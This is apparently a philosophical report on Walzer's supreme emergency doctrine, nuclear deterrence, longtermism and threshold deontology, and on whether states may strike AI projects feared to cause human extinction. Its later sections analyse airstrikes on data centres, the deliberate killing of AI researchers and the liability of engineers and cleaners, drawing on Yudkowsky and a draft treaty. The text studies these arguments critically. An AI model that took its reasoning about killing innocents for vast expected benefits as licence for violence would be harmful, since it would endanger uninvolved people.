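If Waldron is right, the doctrine gives neither side legal permission. Bellamy adds that leaders of the International Criminal Court's member states can face criminal charges under its statute if they order attacks on civilians, whatever their reasons. That answers the symmetry complaint legally, but Walzer also tells leaders what they morally must do in an emergency, and a moral permission applies to anyone in the same situation.

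A leader's sincere belief is not enough to establish a supreme emergency, because Walzer requires that the perception of danger not be "hysterical or self-serving". This excludes most false claims. But suppose a third country plants forged documents that give each of two small neighbouring countries good evidence that the other is about to exterminate it. Each government studies the evidence, takes advice, finds no other defence and bombs the other's cities. Both governments have met Walzer's requirements, yet both peoples suffer something close to the disaster their leaders were trying to prevent.

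Ordinary self-defence has a similar problem, since two people can each reasonably mistake the other for a murderer. We don't abolish the right of self-defence for that reason. But those two people each aim at the supposed attacker, whereas the two governments are aiming at children. Symmetry is therefore a drawback of the doctrine itself, not just of its misuse. The drawback is smaller if leaders must count the enemy's likely retaliation when judging whether an attack would cause a worse disaster.

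### An emergency without an end

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had good reason to fear destruction by the other, and each threatened to destroy the other's cities if attacked. Walzer discusses these threats in the chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* that follows his account of the British bombing and Hiroshima, and asks whether a state may threaten an act that would be monstrous to carry out.

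The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road deaths over a holiday weekend by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Even if everyone drove carefully and no baby died, it would be wrong to use babies this way. Walzer thinks this comparison exaggerates the harm. The babies would be captive and probably traumatised for life, while people under nuclear threat live normal lives and seldom think about the threat.

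He prefers to imagine a state that deters murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the police never had to kill anyone, they would be committed to murder and ready to carry it out. Nuclear deterrence involves the same commitment, because thousands of people are trained and ready to launch missiles if ordered. A government could not escape responsibility by having a computer launch the missiles automatically, since the people who programmed it would have planned the killing.

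Walzer nevertheless accepts deterrence for the time being. He thinks a country without a nuclear deterrent would be at the mercy of any nuclear power willing to blackmail or destroy it, and that no other defence would help. He concludes that "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". Threatening mass murder is wrong, but it seems defensible to him because it may prevent mass murder.

This argument relaxes the conditions he applied to Britain. For Britain, the danger had to be something like Nazism. In the nuclear case, he says the argument for deterrence doesn't depend on Stalinism being a great evil, and that a threat to a country's central values as an independent nation-state is enough. He had also treated Britain's emergency as lasting two years, but the nuclear emergency has no end in sight. The imminence condition doesn't shorten it, because a danger can be imminent for decades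 if missiles could arrive within half an hour on any day.

A defender of Walzer can say that Walzer allows only the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thinks carrying it out would be pure destruction, since it could no longer protect anybody. The American diplomat George Kennan said he would not want to retaliate against the enemy's cities even after a nuclear attack had killed and injured millions of Americans. Walzer calls this view humane, but says it "should probably be whispered, rather than published", because deterrence depends on the enemy being unsure whether there would be retaliation.

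But a credible threat requires forces that could carry it out, and keeping those forces ready is risky. Suppose the chance that deterrence fails is 1 per cent a year. Over two years the risk is about 2 per cent, but over fifty years it is nearly 40 per cent. A leader who could justify this risk for the length of Britain's emergency might not be able to justify it for half a century.

Ramsey worried that if people come to believe that deterrence is wicked but see no way to avoid wickedness, they will "set no limits on it". He therefore looked for a form of deterrence that did not involve an immoral threat. The United States would aim only at military targets, and the enemy would hold back because so many civilians were bound to die as a side effect.

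Walzer replies that these civilian deaths would deter an enemy only if there were an enormous number of them, far more than the military targets could justify. And if the strategy relies on those deaths, its planners can't dismiss them as a side effect. This is a convincing criticism of Ramsey's proposal, but it doesn't remove his worry. Walzer admits that Ramsey is right about conventional war. He insists only that nobody has found plausible limits for nuclear war, and that the nuclear danger doesn't justify acting wickedly in other wars.

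Other writers have been less willing to accept a permanent emergency. Shue (2012), in *Liberalism*, begins with Walzer's passage about it and argues that weapons of mass destruction cannot be justified. Bass, in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, examines supreme emergency alongside other arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, such as self-defence and nationalism. He finds most of these arguments badly flawed, as well as the arguments for letting many of the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. He proposes a stringent test based on the ordinary rules of just war theory.

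A lasting exception also needs an organisation to carry it out. Shue has argued elsewhere that a preventive attack can sometimes be a permissible exception to the rule against violating individual rights. *Not making exceptions*, a reply to him, compares such attacks with torture and argues that it would be far too dangerous to set up a bureaucracy that specialised in them. A cabinet that orders one desperate raid can go back to the normal rules, but a permanent force, which nuclear deterrence requires, has staff, budgets and plans that make the exception routine.

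Walzer tries to keep the exception from becoming permanent by insisting that supreme emergency is "never a stable position". He says states must look for other ways to keep the peace, and even take risks to find them. The requirement is sensible, but he sets no deadline and does not say who should judge whether a state is trying hard enough. Nearly fifty years later, nine countries have a total of about twelve thousand nuclear warheads. The critics have found a fault in the doctrine as Walzer applied it. Someone could still accept the exception for a short emergency and reject its extension to deterrence, but they would have to add a time limit.

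### How many people a leader may kill

Walzer also limits the number of victims only by usefulness and proportionality. When he criticises Ramsey, he remarks that proportionality "tends to fade away" when theorists rework it, but this can also happen in his own doctrine.

On the simplest reading, an attack is proportionate if it kills no more people than it is expected to save. If an enemy threatens *L* lives and an attack would reduce the probability of losing them by *p*, a leader may kill up to *p* × *L* people. The table compares this with the stricter rule that an attack must save a thousand lives for each person it kills.

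| Lives under threat | Reduction in the probability of losing them | Deaths allowed at one life saved per death | Deaths allowed at a thousand lives saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 percentage points | 50,000 | 50 |
| 10 million | 50 percentage points | 5 million | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 5 percentage points | 500,000 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 5 percentage points | 50 million | 50,000 |

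On the simple reading, a threat to ten million lives could justify an attack that kills half a million people, even if the attack would probably fail. The stricter rule allows far fewer deaths, but that number also grows with the feared loss. A threshold deontologist who uses a ratio therefore has no ceiling either. That isn't necessarily a fault, since it would be odd if a leader could do no more to save ten million people than to save ten thousand.

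Walzer has difficulty setting a limit because he has no required ratio of lives saved to lives taken, since he doubts that the permission is a matter of arithmetic. Even requiring one life saved per death would be stricter than the exception as people usually understand it, which would let the small community Benbaji imagines kill more innocent people than it saves. And if the loss is beyond measurement, as Walzer says a Nazi victory would have been, multiplying it by a small probability doesn't produce a limit.

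The requirement that violence help avert the disaster restrains a leader more. If burning one city would avert it, nobody may burn a second. Coleman's view also supports this limit. On that view, the familiar rules for justified violations of rights still apply in a supreme emergency, and those rules never allow more harm than necessary. So it is unfair to say that the doctrine permits slaughter for its own sake.

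However, a requirement that killing be useful still allows as many deaths as it takes to avert the disaster, even if that is ten million. It also does little to restrain attacks meant to break an enemy's will, because when one raid fails, its planners can always argue that the next will succeed. Speer thought six further attacks would have broken German war production. At Hamburg's death toll, they would have killed about 220,000 more people, and a British planner who agreed with Speer could have called all of those deaths useful.

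Walzer's reasons suggest one limit, though he never states it. He allows the exception because the destruction of a people is so terrible, and this must be as true of the enemy's people as of one's own. A leader who exterminated another people to save their own would cause a disaster at least as great as the one they prevented. Benbaji's small community might therefore be allowed to destroy some of its enemy's cities, but not to wipe out the enemy's whole population.

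This limit is very high, and it applies only when a single people is in danger. If an enemy threatened to exterminate ten peoples, destroying one to save them would be the smaller disaster, so the same reasoning would permit it. If the threat were human extinction, the largest possible loss, that reasoning would permit destroying almost any number of peoples, provided that some survived.

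## Human extinction as a supreme emergency

Walzer mentions human extinction only in passing in "Emergency Ethics", as the one loss greater than the loss of a community. He was writing about nations, but the remark suggests that extinction is grave enough for his doctrine to apply. If the loss of one community can justify killing civilians, the loss of every community should too.

People disagree about what has to be in danger for a supreme emergency, but extinction qualifies on all four of the readings that Primoratz found in Walzer, because it would leave no peoples, no states, and nobody to tell right from wrong.

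Walzer's rule against causing a worse disaster hardly restrains a leader once the whole species is at stake. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, points out that the destruction of humanity is Walzer's only example of something worse than the loss of a community.

Sandin thinks the limit is hard to apply even when only a nation is in danger. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might start a chain reaction through the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. Emergencies are urgent and chaotic, so leaders are worse than usual at predicting what their measures will do.

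### An emergency without an enemy

The philosopher Daniel Statman noticed three features of the situations in which people usually invoke supreme emergency:

- The danger is to a particular community, not just to a large number of unrelated people.
- An enemy has caused the danger on purpose.
- The people harmed by the emergency measures belong to the enemy's side.

Extinction caused by AI might have none of these features. It would threaten every community, the developers would not want anyone to die, and anyone a government killed to prevent it would be one of the people in danger.

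An exception is easier to defend when everyone is in danger. Sandin imagines a small community that can save itself only through a measure that kills people all over the world, such as everyone above a certain age. No other community would be destroyed, but far more people would die than the small community contains. Walzer's doctrine seems to allow this, which Sandin counts against it. A threat to the whole species is different, because no community would be sacrificing outsiders who would otherwise be safe. Sandin also doubts that the end of a community is always as terrible as Walzer thinks, since communities come and go without morality disappearing. That doubt doesn't apply to extinction, because no other community would be left.

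The lack of an enemy is a more serious problem for the exception. Statman thinks that if anything can justify the exception, it is self-defence. Benbaji explains that this would account for the common view that a small community may destroy a much larger aggressor, since a person may kill ten murderers to save his own life. But self-defence permits force only against attackers, so the exception, if justified this way, doesn't cover natural disasters. If an asteroid were about to hit New York, the United States would not be permitted to redirect it to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers.

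Suppose instead that the asteroid would kill everyone on Earth, and that the only way to stop it is to break it up so that one fragment falls on Libya. Many people who would condemn redirecting the smaller asteroid would accept this, because the Libyans would otherwise die with everyone else. Self-defence can't explain the difference, since neither asteroid is an enemy. A better explanation is that breaking up the large asteroid is the lesser evil, or very nearly so, even from the victims' point of view. This still doesn't justify the raid on the town in the virus case, because the raid works only by killing people, while breaking up the asteroid would work just as well if Libya were empty.

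Statman eventually rejected the exception even against the Nazis. He argued that German children and ordinary street cleaners bore no responsibility for what Germany did, so killing them could not be justified as self-defence. Benbaji tries to save Walzer's position by arguing that some murders are worse than others. In what he calls a dehumanising killing, the killer believes that the victim has no moral worth and that the killing promotes the good. Benbaji thinks leaders may sometimes cause a larger number of unjust deaths to prevent killings of this kind, of which the Holocaust is the clearest example.

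An accident at an AI company would not be dehumanising in this sense. The engineers might recklessly take a risk they foresaw, but they would not think their victims worthless. A government that wanted to invoke the exception would therefore have to rely on the number of deaths. More than eight billion deaths may well be enough, but then the argument is ordinary threshold deontology, and Walzer's claims about the special value of communities add little to it.

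A threat of extinction might also arise in peacetime. Supreme emergency is an exception to the rules on how to fight, and it normally applies to a country that is already fighting for a just cause. A government that bombed a company in a peaceful country would be starting the violence, so it would first need to show that it had a right to use force at all.

### The Flu Bug Hatchery

Sandin tests the doctrine with a case he calls the Flu Bug Hatchery. In a poor part of the world, the Farm People live very close to their pigs and ducks, in conditions that help flu viruses mutate. There is compelling evidence that a new, unusually contagious and deadly virus is emerging among them. The Farm People know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. Unless someone acts, large numbers of people will die and "we in our community" will be nearly wiped out. The only way to stop the pandemic is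 to treat the Farm People in ways that would ordinarily be forbidden, such as isolating them or force-feeding them drugs with gruesome and sometimes fatal side effects.

Governments have responded to yellow fever and plague with forced removals and harsh punishments for breaking sanitation rules, which makes the case more plausible.

Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine could cover a case like this, because a disease can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts the reasoning behind the doctrine. Walzer says that when disaster looms, people can't help judging by consequences. Sandin takes him to rely on the principle that "ought implies can", so that nobody has a duty to avoid a way of thinking they can't help. He replies that Walzer's claim is about human psychology, and that it isn't obvious that everyone would be so overwhelmed.

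Orend's account fits the case more easily, since it depends on a struggle for survival and not on an enemy. Orend gives five rules for people in a supreme emergency:

1. Use extreme measures only as a last resort.
2. Declare publicly what you intend to do.
3. Appeal to other countries for help.
4. Act only for the sake of survival.
5. Act only if the measures have a reasonable chance of success.

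He presents these as practical advice for survival, since he thinks every option is morally wrong. Sandin replies that most of them are bad practical advice. If a government announced its plans, the Farm People might hide or flee and spread the virus faster. If the drugs were very unlikely to work but were the only option, a government that cared only about survival would use them anyway. The fifth rule makes sense only as a moral rule, because it would be wrong to expose the Farm People to great danger to reduce everyone else's danger very slightly.

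People who approve of forced treatment in this case need not approve of deliberate killing. If one of the Farm People dies from the drugs, the death does nothing to stop the virus, and the doctors would rather the patient had lived. The case therefore tests whether a government may coerce innocent people and risk their lives, which is a much smaller exception than the one Walzer defends.

### An AI developer who means no harm

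In an AI version of the case, a foreign company is about to finish training a superintelligence. The staff expect it to cure diseases and don't want to hurt anyone. A neighbouring government has compelling evidence that the system will kill everyone, but no time to persuade the staff. It can stop the project only by holding the engineers without trial or destroying the data centre while the night shift is inside.

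Like the Farm People, the engineers are doing their ordinary work and are in as much danger as everyone else, and their good intentions do not reduce that danger. If a government may isolate farming families to stop a pandemic, it is hard to see why it could not detain engineers for a few months to prevent extinction.

But the engineers know far more about the danger than the Farm People do. AI developers have heard the warnings, and some have issued their own. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Sandin distinguishes people who cause a threat unintentionally but culpably from those who cause one through no fault of their own. A developer who understands the evidence and continues anyway is closer to culpable. This makes force against the developer easier to justify than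 force against the Farm People. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a night-shift cleaner, who is no more responsible than Statman's street cleaner.

The evidence is also different. Scientists have studied several flu pandemics, including those of 1918 and 1957, and have some idea of how a new virus would behave. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the argument for expecting one to kill everyone relies on theory and on experiments with less capable systems. The reworked case stipulates compelling evidence, which leaves out much of the real disagreement.

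At most, the analogy supports force against the source of the danger, not bombing the town where the engineers' families live. The equivalent of that bombing in Sandin's case would be killing the Farm People's relatives in another province to frighten the farmers into slaughtering their pigs. Someone willing to force-feed the farmers dangerous drugs could still find that monstrous.

### What extinction would take away

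This report has so far treated the harm of extinction as the deaths of everyone alive. Some philosophers think that is the only harm, while others think the loss of all future generations makes extinction far worse. Their disagreement is clearest in a case where extinction harms nobody alive. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children and the last generation lives comfortably to old age. If only suffering and early death make extinction bad, nothing bad has happened. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

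In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

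This idea is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of its best-known defenders, argues in Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* that we should expect almost all of humanity's wellbeing, knowledge, art and just societies to lie in the future, because the future could be much longer than the past.

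The future plays a more limited role in Walzer's own reasoning. Besides killing everyone, extinction would take away their chance to pass on their way of life, which is a serious loss to them. But the size of that loss doesn't depend on whether they would have had a trillion descendants or a trillion trillion.

### Numbers that overwhelm any threshold

Longtermists often multiply the value of the future by the number of people who might live in it, which has drastic effects on a moral threshold. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of a book by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, Kieran Setiya says utilitarians would have to accept that they should kill a million people if doing so would reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0001 per cent and had no other bad effects.

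A threshold deontologist is supposed to be able to refuse. Suppose that she requires a thousand lives saved for each person killed. The answer then depends on how many future people she counts:

| Lives at stake | Basis for the number | Expected lives saved per person killed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | People alive now | 0.008 |
| 8 trillion | The figure in Setiya's example | 8 |
| 500 trillion | Carl Sagan's estimate for ten million more years on Earth | 500 |
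| 10¹⁸ | Estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill for a future on Earth that includes digital minds | 1 million |
| 10⁵⁸ | Nick Bostrom's estimate for digital minds throughout the universe | 10⁴⁶ |

If she counts only people alive now, the killing takes over a hundred times as many lives as it can be expected to save. With Sagan's estimate of future lives, the expected number saved per death is half her threshold, and with Greaves and MacAskill's it is a thousand times her threshold. She could raise the threshold to a trillion lives saved per death, but the ratio based on Bostrom's estimate would still far exceed it. Any fixed threshold can be met if the estimate of future lives is large enough, and these estimates depend on guesses about space travel and whether computers can be conscious.

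A threshold based on the total number of lives at stake is even worse. If the constraint stops applying once a billion lives are in danger, a one-in-a-million risk of losing 10¹⁸ future lives is more than enough to lift it. Humanity always faces some risk of extinction, so the constraint would never apply. Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent would also be hard to defend, since extinction in a thousand years would prevent nearly as many future lives as extinction next year.

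Sceptics can point out that nobody knows whether killing a million people would lower the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points or raise it by as much, perhaps by starting a war. This is a good practical reason to ignore such calculations. But it makes the constraint on killing depend on ignorance, so a government that thought it had better information could set the constraint aside.

A threshold deontologist has a more principled answer. Moore puts the threshold where the duty to rescue becomes stronger than the duty not to kill. A duty to rescue is owed to people in danger, and someone who will never exist isn't in danger and can't complain that nobody saved them. A threshold deontologist can therefore think that a long future would be enormously valuable, and that governments should spend a great deal to protect it, without counting its inhabitants as people whom killing would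 rescue.

The distinction is between people the catastrophe would kill and people it would prevent from existing, so some people who have yet to be born still count. If a superintelligence killed everyone forty years from now, many of the victims would have been born after today, and they would lose their lives just as we would.

### The warnings of Singer and Torres

Some critics think concern about extinction is dangerous whatever philosophers say about thresholds. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responds to the idea that people alive today may decide whether intelligent life ever fills the galaxy. He warns that this view can shrink every other problem "to almost nothing" and give people a reason to do almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He compares it with Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes,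 and with the Nazi goal of a thousand-year Reich.

Singer compares current longtermists to Marx, who never imagined that a regime would terrorise people in his name. He doesn't accuse them of wanting atrocities. He advises reducing extinction risk by means that also help people living now and in the near future.

Singer, a utilitarian, shares much of the view he is warning about. He had earlier argued, with Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, rather than the billions of painful deaths. He worries about what people will do with such a belief, but doesn't argue that it is false.

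Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his argument applies too widely, since someone could have told the young Singer that concern for billions of farm animals might also lead to atrocities. One reader argued that any view that ranks problems by importance is open to abuse, so what matters is whether its supporters reject violence. Another replied that their reasons for rejecting it matter too. A utilitarian rejects an atrocity because of its expected results and could change her mind if those changed, whereas someone who believes in strong moral constraints rejects it on principle.

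Singer credits his warning to the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argued that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and in *Against longtermism* called it perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. In a later essay for the New Statesman, Torres wrote that violent utopian movements have shared two ingredients, a vision of a future with infinite or astronomical value and a broadly utilitarian belief that ends can justify means, and asked "what exactly is off the table" if the end is paradise.

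Some of Torres's evidence is weaker than it looks. The Current Affairs essay quotes Bostrom as giving the reduction of existential risk all of the top four places among priorities, but his sentence begins by limiting the claim to "standard utilitarians". The New Statesman essay adds that Bostrom would not shy away from preemptive violence. In the 2002 paper where he discusses this, he means states acting as a last resort against a country that is about to release something catastrophic. He is arguing for preventive force, which is controversial, but not for killing civilians on purpose.

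Torres is right about the combination of the two ingredients, as Setiya's example shows. A utilitarian who accepts the larger estimates of future lives has no principled objection to killing a million people for a tiny reduction in risk. The remaining dispute is whether longtermists have to be utilitarians.

### Ord's and MacAskill's replies

In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are fair, but argues that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism such as Ord's. Setiya says that effective altruists, whose movement gave rise to longtermism, need not be utilitarians, and describes their view as a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights.

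Ord and MacAskill both reject serious wrongdoing for the sake of the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warns that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act. He tells readers never to give in to this feeling, because one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause. In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he adds that fully maximising a goal usually leads to very harmful acts if the goal is even slightly wrong or incomplete. For example, a swimmer can train seriously and still live well, but will probably regret sacrificing everything else for a slightly faster time.

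In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives two reasons against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome. Calculations that seem to justify a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, his paper with Greaves, argues that people ought to act for the far future, but the argument covers only situations in which doing so would break no serious moral constraint.

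In praising the animal welfare campaigner Leah Garcés, MacAskill sums up the attitude he admires as "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes his book for saying little about the Haitian revolution, although he uses the abolition of slavery as a major example of moral progress. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force, so cooperation is not the only way such progress happens. But a right to fight slaveholders does not imply a right to kill people who have done nothing wrong.

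These replies show that longtermism doesn't require atrocities, but they don't fully solve the problem of thresholds. Ord's warnings and MacAskill's point about unreliable calculations concern what usually happens, so they can't settle an imagined case in which the killing really would save everyone. MacAskill's other reason is a matter of principle, but its force depends on how strong the constraint against harm is. If high enough stakes can override the constraint, the larger estimates of future lives will always be enough to override it. A longtermist who wants to rule out killing the innocent for the future's sake must either make the constraint absolute or leave people who would never exist out of the calculation.

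A published disclaimer also has limited influence on readers. MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away, and Bankman-Fried became a major donor to longtermist causes. In 2023 a jury convicted him of an enormous fraud. He had heard the case for integrity from the people who made it, though it is hard to know how far his beliefs contributed to the fraud.

### If only the victims count

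Leaving out people who would never exist makes the argument for an exception weaker, but it doesn't defeat it. Extinction would still kill more than eight billion people. A threshold deontologist who requires a thousand lives saved per death can work out how much an attack would have to reduce the risk:

| People killed deliberately | Required reduction in the probability of extinction |
|---|---|
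| 400 | 0.005 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1.25 percentage points |
| 1 million | 12.5 percentage points |
| 8 million | 100 percentage points |
| More than 8 million | No reduction is enough |

Under this limit, a leader could not deliberately kill more than about eight million people, even if extinction were certain and the attack were certain to prevent it. A less demanding ratio would raise the limit, but it would not rise because of speculation about vast numbers of digital minds across galaxies.

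To justify a smaller attack, such as killing the four hundred people in the town, a government would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only one in twenty thousand. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a frightened government could easily persuade itself that almost any raid would achieve it. A threshold deontologist who finds this alarming needs a rule about how good the evidence must be, because the ratio alone does not rule out such a raid.

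## The argument for force against AI projects, premise by premise

The raid on the town is an imaginary case. People who have seriously proposed force against dangerous technology argue only that states should be ready to destroy equipment as a last resort. None of the proposals below appeals to Walzer or to supreme emergency, and they may not need such an exception.

### The proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early argument for force in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he advised keeping "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". His example was nanotechnology. Suppose a laboratory builds an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures from a detailed design. With assemblers, it is much easier to build self-replicating robots that could destroy the biosphere than to build a reliable defence against them. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.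 Most countries agree to regulate them, but a few refuse.

Bostrom thought the other countries should try persuasion and pressure before using force. He argued that the need to prevent humankind's destruction overrides the usual rule against violating a country's sovereignty. But he wanted the attackers to use no more force than necessary, and he thought they might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' decision. He did not propose attacking AI projects. In the same paper, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early because it could help reduce other dangers.

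Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in a 2023 article for TIME magazine. He called on governments to shut down the large clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train AI, and to track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In a passage that Vice quoted, he told them to "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium.

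Critics accused Yudkowsky of wanting to use nuclear weapons, or of encouraging individuals to attack AI companies. He rejects both readings in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He meant force by states, to protect a worldwide ban that was already working. He thinks a conventional missile would be enough and sees no reason to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He compares the ban to tax law, which is also ultimately backed by force that people can avoid by obeying the law. He wants force against AI projects to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" in the same way.

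The most detailed version comes from his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban the largest training runs. Under its Article XII, members may take "Protective Actions" when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. Members may take them against states that never joined the treaty and states that have left it. The article also has safeguards:

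- Members should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
- They may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and they must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- They must state publicly what they are targeting and why, and what would make them stop.
- An Executive Council reviews every action, and can call for sanctions against a member that acted without good reason.

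These safeguards have gaps. Members may skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that expects superintelligence soon may think every case is time-sensitive. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, which are also among the states best able to carry out a strike. The proposed legal basis, the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, is also doubtful, because the article refers to an armed attack and training an AI system is not one.

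### Seven premises

The strongest argument for using force against an AI project needs all of the following:

1. The project is likely to cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe is grave enough to justify acts that would otherwise be wrong.
3. It is imminent.
4. Nothing milder will prevent it.
5. Force will prevent it.
6. Force will not cause something worse.
7. Whoever uses the force has the authority to do so.

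Human extinction is clearly grave enough. Suppose for now that it is also likely and imminent, and that a legitimate coalition of states is deciding what to do. The coalition still has to show that it has no milder option, that force would work, and that the result would not be worse. How much it has to show also depends on the kind of force it means to use.

### Four kinds of strike

Suppose a treaty like the draft is in effect, and a company in a country that never joined is about to train a forbidden system in a large data centre. The coalition could respond in several ways that break different rules:

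| Strike | Rule at stake | Does it need an exception to civilian immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the data centre after a warning, once it is empty | The rule against attacking a country that has not attacked anyone | No |
| Destroying it with the night shift inside | The same rule, plus the limits on side-effect deaths | No, if the deaths are proportionate |
| Killing the researchers on purpose | Civilian immunity | Yes, unless the researchers are liable |
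| Bombing a city until its government gives up the project | Civilian immunity | Yes |

Destroying an empty building violates nobody's right not to be killed, but it starts a conflict with a country at peace. Walzer lets a state strike first only against an enemy that clearly intends harm, and this company intends none. A defender of the strike therefore has to show that an unintended danger can be a just cause for war.

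Bostrom answered by treating the decision to go ahead as itself an act of aggression. He argued that a country that develops such hazardous technology without sufficient regulation puts the world at greater risk than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. The comparison is good if the risk is that high, since nobody would have to wait for untargeted missiles to land before acting. But the dispute is about preventive force, which is used against a danger that is expected but not yet under way. Someone could agree with Bostrom about preventive force and still believe that civilian immunity has no exceptions.

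If the coalition warned the company, staff could use the time to copy the model and send it abroad, though moving tens of thousands of chips would be much harder. If the coalition strikes without warning while people are inside, the case resembles bombing the virus laboratory with residents living above it, and double effect could permit the strike for the same reason. The coalition would still have to choose an hour when few people are at work, if it could do so without losing the target.

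Proportionality is easy to satisfy if we count only the people in the building. If thirty of them die, even someone who required a thousand lives saved per death would need the strike to lower the probability of extinction by only about four in a million. The strike is harder to justify legally, because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lets armies attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action, and a commercial data centre may not do so.

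If the coalition kills the researchers on purpose, their deaths are the means of stopping the project. This could realistically happen, as Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Article XII lists chips, facilities and "assets directly enabling AI development", and does not mention deliberate killing. "Assets" presumably means equipment, but it would be safer for the article to say so.

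Of these strikes, only the attack on a city clearly needs a justification like supreme emergency, and it is also the least likely to help. It would leave the chips untouched and, like the British raids on Cologne and Hamburg, would rely on the hope that bombing civilians would break a country's will.

### Engineers, guards and cleaners

Killing the researchers would need an exception unless they are liable to attack. Walzer thinks an army may attack munitions workers in their factories, because they make what soldiers need to fight, but not in their homes. On his account, an engineer training a dangerous system probably keeps her immunity even at work, because munitions workers lose theirs by supplying an army at war, and her country is at peace.

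McMahan's account, which ties liability to responsibility for a wrongful threat, is less favourable to the engineer. In one of his examples, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of her own and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because she chose to do something she knew carried a small risk to others. If that is enough for liability, an engineer who has heard the warnings about superintelligence and keeps working on it is more clearly liable than the driver. She may sincerely believe that her company is safer than its rivals, but that would only reduce her blame, not remove her responsibility.

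But on McMahan's view, a person is liable to be killed only if killing them would help avert the threat. Yudkowsky gives a strong reason to think that killing an AI researcher would not help. He argues that researchers are all looking for pieces of the same puzzle, so if one died, someone else would find another piece a few months later. A researcher may therefore be partly responsible for the danger without being liable to be killed.

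Someone might reply that the coalition could kill all the researchers who matter, since there are not many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the resources to develop a leading model. But they use these figures to argue that governments could interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the group is small enough to kill, governments could monitor it instead, so killing the researchers is unnecessary. There are also many possible replacements, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. AI systems are joining the workforce too, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the role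 of AI coding agents in AI engineering as already crucial.

The drafters also suggest that countries might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. This would be a severe measure, but a court would have to hear the evidence, and the accused could answer it.

An armed guard at the data centre would threaten only intruders and may not know what the machines are doing. She might become liable if she shot at soldiers who came to switch the machines off, but a missile would kill her before she had threatened anyone. A cleaner has even less to do with the danger and isn't liable on either account. Any strike on an occupied data centre would therefore probably kill people who had kept their right not to be killed, and the coalition could defend those deaths only as a side effect.

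### Whether anything milder would work

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty describes the main alternative to force. It would prohibit clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites, and require member countries to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. Similar arrangements already exist for other weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras.

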